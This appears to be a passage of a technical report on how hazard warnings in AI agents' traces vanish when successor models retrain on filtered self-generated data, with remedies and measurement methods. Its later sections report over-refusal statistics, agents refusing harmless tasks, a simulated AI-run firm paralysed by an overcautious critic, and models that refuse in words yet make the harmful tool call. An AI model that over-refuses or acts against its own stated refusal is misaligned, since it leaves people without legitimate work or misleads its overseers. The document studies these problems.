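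To measure survival, the researchers could then count the planted records in each generation's traces, check whether the model gives the true statement a higher probability than a false alternative, and ask it directly about the password. Most importantly, they could give it the job of changing the password and see whether it stops. Each dangerous job should have a harmless version in which the password unlocks nothing else. A model that stops in both versions has become more hesitant without remembering the hazard.

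The test would need more than 50 warnings. By the earlier calculation, about 27% of single records survive five generations by chance. With 50 records in each group, chance could easily produce a 17-point gap in survival rates in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between survival rates of 27% and 17%, the researchers would need about 265 records in each group. Spreading these records over five or six separate chains would keep warnings as rare in each chain as they are in the running example. Some records should also appear 5 or 20 times, because a model may never learn a fact that appears only once in its training data.

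If warnings disappeared faster than neutral facts under success selection, but at the same rate under random sampling, the filter would be the cause, and developers could fix the problem by changing what counts as success. If warnings disappeared faster even under random sampling, in runs that had finished normally, the cause would more likely be their varied wording or the way models generalize from them, and a better filter would not be enough.

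A team with little computing power could start by measuring a single generation of retraining. Zhang and colleagues did this with clothing images and used the measurements to estimate the chance that a rare category would fail over several generations. The same approach could estimate how quickly each kind of planted record would disappear, and the team could then check the estimate by running a few complete chains.

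## Weighting and reserving data to preserve warnings

Developers can change the next training set without waiting for such an experiment. Remedies range from counting each warning several times to keeping its original text outside the model, and most of them require someone to find the warnings first.

The running example is hardest to repair when the company replaces its traces every round and its filter has a relative retention of 0.5. After five rounds, warnings have fallen from 0.5% to 0.016% of the traces.

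### Giving surviving warnings more weight

The company could leave the traces as they are and make each warning count for more. To raise a share from p to a target q, each warning needs a weight, relative to a routine trace, of

q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

This is the odds the company wants divided by the odds it has. Going from 0.016% back to 0.5% takes a weight of about 32. During training, the developer multiplies each trace's term in the objective by its weight vᵢ:

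L = −Σ vᵢ log p(xᵢ) / Σ vᵢ

To use the formula, the company must know which traces contain warnings and how common warnings were before it began filtering. If it never measured that share, it has to guess the target.

The larger problem is that 0.016% of 10,000 traces is one or two warnings. Statisticians describe how much information weighted data contain by the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

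The effective sample size equals the number of records when their weights are equal, and it falls when a few records dominate. Two warnings with a weight of 32 have as much influence as 64 records with a weight of 1, but their effective sample size is still 2. For the whole training set, the figure is about 8,400 out of 10,000, so a developer who checked only the total would see little sign of a problem. Uneven weights can also shrink the effective sample size when no warning is missing. If one of fifty warnings had a weight of 50 and the rest had a weight of 1, their effective sample size would be about four.

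Weighting cannot restore warnings about a hazard once no records of it remain. Suppose the filter keeps every routine trace and a random half of the warnings, and each successor model writes 10,000 new traces in proportion to its training data. After five rounds, there is a 47% chance that no warnings remain to weight.

Weighting works better when it starts early. If the company doubles the weight of the surviving warnings in every round, their expected share stays at 0.5%. But the filter still removes half of the hazards that appear in only one record in the first round, before any weight applies.

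| Policy | Original hazards with a record after five rounds, on average |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.8 |
| Weight of 32 after the fifth round | 0.8 |
| Double weight in every round | 7.5 |
| Filter never removes warnings | 13 |

Changing the filter therefore saves more hazards than correcting for it afterwards. Chance alone accounts for the 37 that disappear in the last row.

### Weighting outside data against the model's own

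Weights can also favour real data over synthetic data, without anyone labelling the warnings. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) derives the best weight for a developer who combines n new real observations with m synthetic ones from the latest model in each round.

The simplest case is estimating an average. Let r be the share of the total weight that goes to real data, and σ² the variance of a single observation. The expected squared error after round t is

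Vₜ = r²σ²/n + (1 − r)²(σ²/m + Vₜ₋₁)

The last term is there because synthetic data reproduce the previous model's error. With a constant r above zero, the error settles at a steady level, which is lowest when

r = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2, where k = n/m

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The table shows the formula's results for other mixtures. An error of 1 is the error the developer would get by using only the newest real data.

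| Real share of the data | Best weight for real data | Error with plain mixing | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 28% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Plain mixing adds little error when the two sources are equal in size, but when only 1% of the data is real, it leaves about five times as much error as the best weight. He et al. show that the same formula holds for large samples in several other kinds of statistical model. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) also arrives at the golden ratio for models flexible enough to fit their training data exactly, and finds that real data should get at least half the weight in all the settings it covers. None of these results concerns language models.

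The formula also minimizes average error, which barely reflects errors on rare items. If 1,000 fresh outside traces make up a tenth of the training set, about five of them contain a warning. Raising the weight of outside data from 10% to 28% makes those five count as much as 14 would have before, but they still describe only five hazards.

To apply any such weight, a developer must know which records are real and which are synthetic, so the source of each trace has to be kept with its text. He and colleagues designed their method for developers who cannot keep old data, for instance because of California's privacy law. Under that restriction, the error with a constant weight never falls below a certain level, however many rounds follow. If the developer could keep all the real data, the error would keep shrinking in proportion to the number of rounds.

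### Sampling by kind of hazard

A single weight for all warnings favours whichever hazard has the most records. Suppose the archive holds 500 warnings, of which 451 concern one faulty script and the other 49 each concern a different hazard. If the company has room for 100, a random choice would include only about ten of the 49 single warnings. In stratified sampling, the company sorts the warnings by hazard and takes one from each group, which covers every hazard in 50 places. The remaining 50 places can go to warnings about the faulty script.

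The same idea slows losses that occur by chance. Without a filter, about 13 of the fifty hazards remain after five generations. If the company divides the warnings' total weight equally among the surviving hazards in each round, a hazard with one record gets as much weight as a hazard with six, and about 18 remain.

Scoring traces one at a time can't achieve this, because the value of a second warning about a hazard depends on whether the first is already in the set. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) compares scoring records individually with judging them as a group, using web pages that a model had rephrased, with up to 50 rephrasings per page. It finds that group judgment becomes more necessary as the training data become more synthetic. Its tests concern general text quality, but the same difficulty arises when a set contains fifty reports of one script.

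Stratification depends on the choice of categories. If a single category covers all backup problems, its one place could go to a warning about one of the two faulty backup scripts described earlier, and the warning about the other would be lost. If every trace had its own category, the sorting would do nothing. The company also needs a category for warnings that fit nowhere else, because a list written before a new hazard appeared has no place for it.

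### Curated batches

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied the loss of minority groups from training data and tested a form of stratified sampling over many generations of image models. They drew on algorithmic reparation, a proposal to use models to redress past discrimination instead of only equalizing a score between groups.

Their procedure, STAR, builds each training batch in four steps:

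1. It draws a pool of images somewhat larger than the batch, by 25% in most of the tests.
2. Labelling models assign each image to a category, such as a combination of group and class.
3. It fills an equal quota of places for each category, as far as the pool allows.
4. It fills any empty places at random from the rest of the pool, mostly with majority images.

Without the STAR procedure, one chain of models trained on celebrity photographs stopped producing the minority group entirely. Applying STAR to the image generators preserved a better balance of groups and classes in all four image collections, but applying it only to the classifiers that used the generated images gave inconsistent results.

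The procedure failed when the pool contained too few examples of a group to fill its quota. In a collection of faces from seven racial groups, the first generator produced so few images of the smallest groups that their quotas stayed empty. Warnings are even rarer. A batch of 100 traces with 25 places reserved for warnings would draw on a pool of 125 traces, and at a rate of 0.5%, that pool would contain at least one warning only about half the time. Filling all 25 places would require a pool of about 5,000 traces.

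Wyllie and colleagues also point out that the procedure selects rare items more often than majority items, so the labelling model has more chances to mislabel them and they go through more generations of copying. Drawing the quota from original records would avoid the repeated copying.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study models that train on their own output after a reward function has picked the best of it. The output narrows with one fixed reward, but they prove that with several rewards, under certain conditions, the model settles on a mixture that gives some probability to what each reward favours. This mixture is a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, a rule that divides a benefit by maximizing the product of the parties' gains. Because the product is zero if any party gains nothing, the rule does not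 sacrifice one party completely for the others.

By analogy, an operations team could score its traces separately for finished work and justified stops, then use both scores to select which traces to keep. That might protect escalations as a type, but it would not protect a particular warning that did not score highly on either.

### Reserving original records

The company can avoid relying on the latest model altogether by including the original fifty warnings in every generation's training set. This reserved quota keeps a record of every hazard, regardless of what the filter removes from the new traces or how the random draws turn out.

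A quota can still push the share of warnings too high. Suppose each training set contains the fifty originals and 9,950 new traces, with no filter. The new traces already contain about 50 warnings, so the first successor learns from a set in which warnings make up 1% instead of 0.5%. It then writes more warnings, the company adds the same fifty originals again, and by the tenth training set the share is 5.4%. If a filter removes half of the new warnings, the share settles at about 1%. The company can prevent the rise by reducing the weight of new warnings so that they and the originals together make up its 0.5% target. It should still keep the new warnings, because they may concern hazards that the originals do not cover.

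The quota also has to grow with the data. Fifty warnings are 0.5% of 10,000 traces but 0.08% of 60,000, so a company with a growing archive needs to set the quota as a percentage rather than a fixed number.

The number of real records needed depends on what happens to the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues show this in experiments on clothing images with different quotas of fresh real images, a fifth of them bags. As before, a run failed if the most typical bags ended below half their original share.

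| Fresh real images out of 128 | Noise added to generated images | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42% |
| 72 | No | 9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35% |
| 112 | Yes | 8% |

A quota of 72 was enough only when there was no noise. Zhang and colleagues drew their real images at random, so a set of eight would often include none of the most typical bags. A quota of only rare records could be smaller, but someone would first have to identify those records.

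Reserved records can also go out of date. If the company has retired a script, a warning about it takes up a place that a warning about a current hazard could use, and it trains the successor to avoid something harmless. Someone has to check whether each hazard still exists, which requires knowing where the warning came from. A model may also fail to learn a record that is in its training set, as the face generator that stopped drawing glasses suggests.

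### Training less on confident predictions

The remedies above work on whole records. *ForTIFAI* changes the objective for individual tokens and needs no labels at all. It starts from the observation that a model is usually more confident about text it wrote itself than about other text. Its truncated cross-entropy ignores any token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold γ:

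loss = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

With γ at 0.9, a model trained on "this password also unlocks the payment system" might learn nothing from "system", which is easy to predict after "payment", but it would still learn from "payment". The method also partly corrects itself. If a successor starts to forget a stock phrase, its confidence drops below the threshold and the model learns from the phrase again, as long as the phrase still appears in the data.

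The researchers tested this on two models of about a billion parameters. In each round, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text and the researchers added a new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. They then checked whether the model still preferred true statements from the first batch to false ones, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for a Llama model trained on Wikipedia articles. It includes focal loss, which gradually reduces the influence of confident predictions instead of cutting them off.

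| Objective | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.3% | 77.9% | 73.7% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| Focal loss | 82.7% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 74.6% | 70.8% | 68.1% |
| Truncated, γ = 0.9 | 81.5% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 74.8% | 71.2% | 68.2% |

The truncated objective slowed the decline but did not stop it. *ForTIFAI* reports in its abstract that models lasted 2.3 times as long before falling below 75%, but gives 1.7 times in its conclusion. Interpolating between the rounds in the table also gives about 1.7. Across both models and both data sets, the same calculation gives values from 0.9 to 3.4, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and in one case there was none.

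The method can't distinguish a rare warning from a rare mistake. A garbled command is as surprising as an unusual hazard, and ignoring the easy tokens gives both more influence. *ForTIFAI* reports a simulation in which the data followed a bell curve whose spread shrank quickly under the standard objective. A threshold of 0.85 delayed the shrinkage, but 0.80 was too low, and the spread could grow without limit.

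The effect is also much smaller than that of a 32-fold weight. If a model predicts 90% of the tokens in its training data with a probability of 0.95 and the other 10% with a probability of 0.1, the high-probability tokens contribute only 17% of the total loss. Removing them increases the relative influence of the rest by about a fifth. That might slow the early decline of warnings, but it could not restore them after five rounds of filtering.

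### An archive outside the weights

If a company keeps the exact text of each warning outside the model, it can restore a warning that has disappeared from every later training set. This archive can also supply the reserved quota, and the harness can show an agent the relevant entry while it works, without retraining.

Each entry should contain the original words, the run they came from, the date, the system concerned and whether anyone has since fixed the problem. Wyllie and colleagues similarly suggest that developers adopt archivists' standards for describing where training data in general came from. They propose this in their conclusion as one way to limit the damage that models do to later data sets, but did not test it.

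The memory experiments described earlier support keeping the text verbatim, because models did best when they had the raw records or could look up the original passages. If the company has to merge entries to save space, it should at least link each merged entry to its sources.

The archive's main weakness is that an agent may not find the warning it needs. An agent that suspected a problem with a password could search for it, but the warning matters most to an agent that suspects nothing. A search based on the wording of the task might also fail, since "replace old passwords" has little in common with "payments could stop". The harness could instead look up every password, database or script by its identifier just before the agent changes it, so the warning would appear even if the agent didn't search for it. This would miss a hazard that applied to a whole class of systems, unless someone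 had listed every system in the class.

An agent may also misjudge what it retrieves. Kwon's experiments suggest that labels and named sources do not reliably prevent this, so the harness or a person should check an entry's source and date before the agent sees it. The archive also raises a privacy problem, because deletion rules often cover the details that make a warning useful.

### Finding the warnings

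Most of these remedies require the company to know which of its 10,000 traces contain warnings. Escalations are often easy to find because they end with a recognizable action, such as a message to the engineer on duty. Near-miss reports and objections are harder to find because they are ordinary sentences within longer runs. A developer would probably combine a keyword search with a language model that reads each trace, and have people check a sample of the results.

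A labelling model that finds 80% of the warnings leaves ten of the fifty out of the quota, the archive and the weighting. Those ten then make up a smaller share of the training than before, because the other forty get extra weight. The model is also unlikely to miss warnings at random. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* notes that automated filters may be biased against uncommon uses of language and remove authentic but rare text. A labelling model might similarly recognize "WARNING: do not run this script" and miss "I'm not sure anyone has tested the rollback". The work of Qiao and colleagues on narrow references suggests that a model that learned to label from one team's warnings could also overlook another team's.

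Labelling again in every round can compound the errors. If each round's labelling model independently missed 20% of the remaining warnings, and the company kept only those the model found, about 16 of the fifty would remain after five rounds. If the company instead labelled the original traces once and stored the labels with the text, it would lose only ten. It could then search the same traces again with a better model.

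Large weights also make false alarms more damaging. If a labelling model wrongly flags 1% of routine traces, or about 100, and each gets a weight of 32, they would make up almost a quarter of the training data, far more than the one or two real warnings. Someone should therefore read every flagged trace before the company gives it a large weight, which is feasible for a hundred traces.

Estimating how many warnings the labelling missed is harder. If ten remain among 9,960 unflagged traces, a person who read 500 of those at random would probably find none. The company can instead compare two independent searches, as ecologists do when they count animals they can't all see. If one labelling method finds 40 warnings, another finds 35, and 28 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. The estimate is too low if both methods miss the same unusual wording, as two similar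 language models might. The company can test for that by hiding known warnings with varied wording among the traces and counting how many each method finds.

### Measuring survival

General measures of quality are a poor guide to whether these methods have worked. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on professional biographies it had written, and tracked the gap in how well it identified the professions of men and women. In the first round, when the model completed the openings of real biographies, the gap grew from 13.2 to 15.8, while the score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round, the gap was 19.4 and the knowledge score had dropped to 32.1%. Perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which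 was becoming easier to predict.

The gap sometimes shrank after growing. When the model wrote new biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. A developer who tested only the last model would have missed the increase.

Measuring each model against the one before can be just as misleading. In Wyllie and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits, classifiers lost 10% to 15% of their accuracy on the original data over 40 generations, yet appeared almost perfectly accurate when judged by their predecessors' labels. The company should therefore write down its fifty hazards at the start, keep the list outside the training loop, and test every generation against it.

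The basic measure is survival by distinct hazard, the share of the fifty original hazards that still have a record. If 50 warnings cover only 13 of those hazards, survival is 26%. A record should count only if it describes the specific hazard, so a general caution about passwords does not count as a record of the fact about the payment system.

A second measure, adapted from the one in *ForTIFAI*, tests what the model has learned. The developer can give the model the start of a statement, such as "this password also unlocks", and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "the payment system" than to a false alternative, such as "the staff directory". Since guessing is right half the time, a score of 75% means the model has learned about half of the hazards. With only fifty questions, guessing alone moves the score by about seven points in either direction, so each hazard needs several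 questions.

A model may pass that test and still change the password, so the developer also needs to run the paired dangerous and harmless jobs from the direct test in a copy of the real system, where mistakes do no damage. Running each job with and without the archive would show whether the agent gets the warning from its weights, from retrieval or not at all. Each job also needs repeating, because an agent that stops in all ten trials could still go ahead as often as 26% of the time, at 95% confidence.

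## How much weight warnings should get

Restoring warnings to 0.5% of the traces, their share before any filtering, assumes that the first agent warned roughly as often as it should have. It may have missed most hazards, or stopped for things that didn't matter. Giving warnings more weight can also make a successor stop more often, and every unnecessary stop wastes someone's time.

### What too much caution costs

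Over-refusal is already common. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long simulated jobs in areas such as finance and software operations. Over-refusal rates ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 17%. The models that refused too much were not safer. Mistral Large 3 also had the highest rate of unsafe completions, at 58%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, at 2%. These preliminary results suggest that much over-refusal comes from failing to tell dangerous jobs from harmless ones, a problem that general caution would not fix.

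Within one model, adding refusals can reduce harmful actions but increase refusals of harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues, whose agents became less safe after remembering harmless tasks, also gave agents 50 harmful tasks to learn from and controlled whether their memory of those tasks contained only refusals, only completed harmful tasks, or both. Remembering completed harmful tasks made the agents less safe. Remembering refusals largely prevented this, but success on harmless tasks dropped notably because the agents began to refuse those too. In the household tests, results with mixed memories fell between those of the other two conditions. They report the trade-off as curves over time rather than as a single rate, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

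Training on refusals also affects models unevenly. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse harmful requests in writing, from examples without tool calls. Afterwards, three combinations of model and training method still made 95% to 99% of the tool calls that harmless requests needed. Llama-3.2-3B made 80.7%, and two other models stopped calling tools for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

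The same experiments confirmed that a model can refuse in its written answer and make the harmful tool call anyway. An agent that learned only from the text of warnings might warn that a password also unlocks the payment system, then change the password anyway. Training examples should therefore include what the agent did after the warning.

### How much refusal data is enough

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of refusal data used to train a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent could decline to answer if it found too little evidence. Up to 30% of the supervised fine-tuning examples showed a refusal, and up to 30% of the reinforcement learning questions had no answer. The researchers ran reinforcement learning both from scratch and on a model that had already learned to search from supervised examples.

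The table shows the outcomes per 100 test questions. In the last row, the agent's reward for declining depended on the question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no refusals | 53.0 | 47.0 | 0 |
| Supervised, 10% refusals | 52.5 | 36.6 | 10.9 |
| Supervised, 30% refusals | 50.5 | 38.8 | 10.7 |
| Reinforcement from scratch, all answerable | 47.2 | 52.3 | 0.5 |
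| Reinforcement from scratch, 30% unanswerable | 30.5 | 17.3 | 52.2 |
| Reinforcement after supervised start, 30% unanswerable | 55.7 | 42.5 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement after supervised start, adjusted reward | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

A small number of supervised refusals prevented about 20 wrong answers for every right answer lost. Tripling their share brought no further benefit. Reinforcement learning from scratch prevented 35 wrong answers but lost 17 right ones. The same 30% share produced refusal rates from 2% to 52%, depending on how the model was trained, so a developer can't set a model's level of caution just by choosing a percentage of warnings.

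Rewarding refusals directly was even less predictable. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.05, an agent that maximizes its reward should decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. But an agent trained from scratch with these rewards declined 99.9% of the questions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues point out that declining is much easier than carrying out several searches, so a model can settle into declining before it learns to search.

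Their solution pays more for declining hard questions. They first measure how often a version of the model that never declines answers each question correctly. If that rate is p, the basic reward for declining is

1 − p^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, is a setting they call "courage". At γ = 0.2, answering pays better whenever the chance of success is above about 25%. A further adjustment reduces the reward when the agent declines more often than expected across a batch of questions. Compared with the same training without a reward for declining, this prevented about 16 wrong answers per 100 and lost about two right ones.

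An operations team could similarly reward escalation more on jobs that earlier agents often got wrong. But this would do little for the fifty hazards in the running example, because a team can't reliably estimate a failure rate from a single record.

### Stopping or finding a safe way on

An agent that notices a hazard can sometimes still do the rest of the job. If it is replacing old passwords and finds that one also unlocks the payment system, it could replace the others, leave that one alone and report why.

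In *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared examples of stopping with examples of continuing safely. They made the second kind by adding a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or a fake copy of a website, to ordinary computer tasks while leaving a safe way to finish. They kept a run only if the agent recognized the hazard and completed the task without triggering it. Their software checked every step, so an agent could not trigger the hazard and then hide the evidence.

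The full training set had 2,199 ordinary runs, 460 safe continuations and 81 refusals of tasks that were harmful or had no safe way to finish. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different mixtures for the same number of steps, then measured its success on ordinary tasks and how often it avoided harm in risky ones.

| Training examples | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
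|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and safe continuations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary runs and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Refusals accounted for most of the harm avoided, although they made up only 3% of the full set. Safe continuations helped the agent keep working. Replacing them with more refusals left harm avoidance about the same but lowered completion of ordinary tasks by 6.5 points. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised completion to 54.2% and lowered harm avoidance only slightly, to 64.3%.

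The measure of harm avoided counts every run without a harmful result, including runs in which the agent refused or failed, so it does not show how often the agent completed the task safely.

A filter for finished tasks would keep the safe continuations and discard the refusals, leaving roughly what the second row of the table shows. Harm avoidance would then be 13.0% instead of 66.3%. This is some of the best evidence that losing a few records of stopping can matter within a single generation. Still, the refusals taught a general habit, and the test did not check whether the agent remembered particular hazards.

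The result supports filling a reserved quota with both escalations and runs in which the agent reported a hazard and finished safely. If the quota held only escalations, the successor would learn when to stop but would see few examples of what else it could do.

### Whether accounts of failure teach failure

A model trained on near-miss reports might learn to make the mistakes they describe. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on code with security flaws. The model wrote flawed code in 16.7% of tests before fine-tuning, 76.7% after training on flawed code with labels such as "DO NOT USE", and 83.3% after training on flawed code without labels. The model trained on labelled code also put a warning label in every output, so it had learned to write the warning and the flaw together.

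Fine-tuning on prose descriptions of the flaws, without any code, led to flawed code in 33.3% of tests. If each condition had 30 outputs, as the percentages suggest, that is five more flawed outputs than before fine-tuning, a difference that could be chance. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of content, but it is a good reason not to train on a dangerous command just because a warning accompanies it.

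Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect in a much larger experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text of which about 1% described how AI systems behaved in high-stakes situations. Each model then had to choose between a responsible action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. Stories about AI systems that behaved badly raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but had no effect on topics the stories did not cover. Stories about AI systems that behaved well lowered the share from 45% to 9%, and also reduced it on other topics.

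The good examples mentioned a bad option, but this did not make them harmful because they explained why the AI had rejected it. After every model received the same further training, the one trained on the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained without added stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make it easier for later training to correct bad behaviour.

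Developers can also use a failure without training the model to imitate it. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which a model sees one of its own failed runs, with a description of what went wrong, and writes corrected versions. Automatic checks discard corrections that are unsafe or invalid, or that needlessly refuse the task. The model then trains only on the corrected run, with the failed one as context. After two rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 81.2% to 54.0%. Its task success rose from 13.2% to 39.2%, and its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 10.4% to 8.2%.

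The record of a near miss often includes the correction. For the live customer database, the company could give the wrong command a weight of zero, as Slinko and colleagues do with harmful steps, and train only on the parts where the agent notices the address, corrects it and reports what nearly happened. The model should then learn to report the mistake without learning to make it, although nobody appears to have tested this on near misses.

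Lessons from failure can also help when an agent reads them in its prompt. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that written lessons from failed runs helped more overall than lessons from successful ones. Lessons from failures did best on search tasks, where they ruled out poor strategies and improved results by 14.3% over an agent without lessons. On tasks that mainly involved carrying out actions, lessons from successes worked best.

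Reading the raw record of a failure can make an agent perform worse. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history of an agent working in a simulated household. One failed action lowered the agent's success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Part of the drop came from the extra length, but the failures lowered the rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of the same length did. An archive could therefore keep the full error log for people to check and give the agent only the warning.

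### Warnings that don't apply

Even a correct lesson about a hazard can do harm when the hazard is absent. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that keeps a playbook of lessons in its prompt. In one run on a simulated shopping site, the agent found a product that matched the request but kept comparing alternatives because of its lessons about failed searches, and never bought anything. Removing the lessons about failures raised the agent's average score on new shopping tasks from 0.335 to 0.391, and the share of steps it completed on other websites from 56.2% to 64.3%.

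Ji and colleagues instead keep the lessons outside the prompt and show at most five when a monitor detects a matching failure. They save a new lesson only if the agent then recovers. This system scored 0.495 and 72.9% on the same two sets of tasks. To test the effect of intervening, they took 200 points where the system had intervened and continued each run both with and without the intervention. The final score was better with the intervention in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101.

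This would come too late for many warnings, such as the one about the shared password. Searching the archive just before each change would also keep irrelevant warnings out of the prompt, and show the relevant one in time.

Some warnings become outdated. Suppose engineers start with the fifty hazards and fix a fifth of those remaining each year. After five years, only about 16 of the warnings would still be correct (50 × 0.8⁵). An agent that obeys the other 34 gets no evidence that they are outdated, because it never tries the actions they forbid. Its successor then trains on these cautious traces and learns to avoid actions that are now safe. The company can break this cycle by occasionally testing old hazards in a copy of the system.

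An engineer who retires a script can delete the warning about it from the archive the same day, but a successor model that learned the warning in training may avoid the script until the next retraining. Facts that change often, such as which password unlocks what, are therefore better kept in the archive, while training can teach the more lasting habits of checking and reporting.

### The firm that never shipped a product

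Too much weight on objections can also paralyse an organization. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) simulated a technology company from 1990 to 2040 in nine periods, with language models playing its staff. In each period, departments suggested strategies, a critic attacked every proposal, and the company chose a plan. A model acting as judge then scored the plan and wrote down lessons for later periods.

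In one of four runs, the critic set numerical conditions for abandoning each plan, such as stopping if fewer than three of ten support managers confirmed that a problem kept recurring. The board adopted the conditions every time. The company ran manual trials for fifty years and never built a product.

It also received the highest average score for the periods the judge could compare with history, 66.0 against 60.0 to 65.0 for the other runs. The scoring rewarded discipline and penalized apparent use of hindsight, but did not measure whether the company ended up in a valuable business. Ghosh calls this state a "caution attractor". A developer who scored agents only on the accidents they avoided could reward the same behaviour.

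Four runs without controls cannot show that the critic caused the paralysis. That company's written lessons were also unusual, because all of them were about how to test ideas and none were about technology or markets. The runs used only two models, the models in the later runs had probably seen records of the first run, and the same model played both staff and judge in each run. The simulation illustrates a possible failure but gives no estimate of how often it would happen.

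The first run also shows how dissent can be overrated. Its final summary listed an objection from each of the first eight periods that had proved right, but nobody counted the objections that had proved wrong. An agent that objects to everything will sometimes be right, so a company needs to record how all of an agent's objections turned out to learn how much weight they deserve.

### Choosing a threshold

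The right amount of caution depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose an agent can stop and ask an engineer, which costs C in lost time, and the engineer always recognizes a real hazard. If the agent goes ahead and the hazard is real, the company loses L. When the chance that the hazard is real is p, going ahead costs pL on average, so the agent should stop if

p > C / L

If a stop costs $20 and an accident costs $2,000, the agent should stop and ask whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%, so it should ask even when there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong. If an accident costs only $200, the threshold is 10%.

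Suppose 50 of the agent's next 10,000 jobs involve a real hazard, and the developer can choose among several successors that differ in how readily they stop. The detection rates in the table are invented.

| Successor | Hazards caught | Harmless jobs stopped | Total cost if an accident costs $2,000 | Total cost if an accident costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 0% | 0% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
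| Reluctant | 60% | 0.5% | $41,595 | $5,595 |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | $20,850 | $11,850 |
| Anxious | 98% | 20% | $42,780 | $40,980 |
| Always stops | 100% | 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The moderate agent is the cheapest when accidents cost $2,000, even though about 11 of every 12 stops are unnecessary. When accidents cost $200, the reluctant agent is the cheapest, and the moderate one costs more than an agent that never stops. A single weight for all warnings would be too low for expensive accidents or too high for cheap ones. The company could weight each warning by the likely loss.

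The calculation assumes the engineer stays attentive. The moderate agent interrupts about 543 times, compared with 80 for the reluctant one. If that many interruptions led the engineer to dismiss three in ten of the real hazards, the moderate agent's cost would rise to $47,850, and the reluctant one would be cheaper even for accidents that cost $2,000.

The same threshold applies to old warnings. If each warning was correct when the agent wrote it, and engineers fix a fifth of the remaining hazards every year, a five-year-old warning still has about a 33% chance of being correct. A warning would be worth a $20 check for more than 20 years with a 1% threshold, and for about ten years with a 10% threshold. Age alone is a poor reason to delete a warning about an expensive accident, as long as the agent responds by checking rather than abandoning the job.

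To find the real detection rates, a developer could train several successors, each with a different weight on warnings, and run each one on the paired dangerous and harmless jobs. The harmless jobs need the larger sample. An agent that wrongly stops on 0.5% of harmless jobs would do so once in 200 on average, and a test of that size would have about a 37% chance of recording no false alarms.
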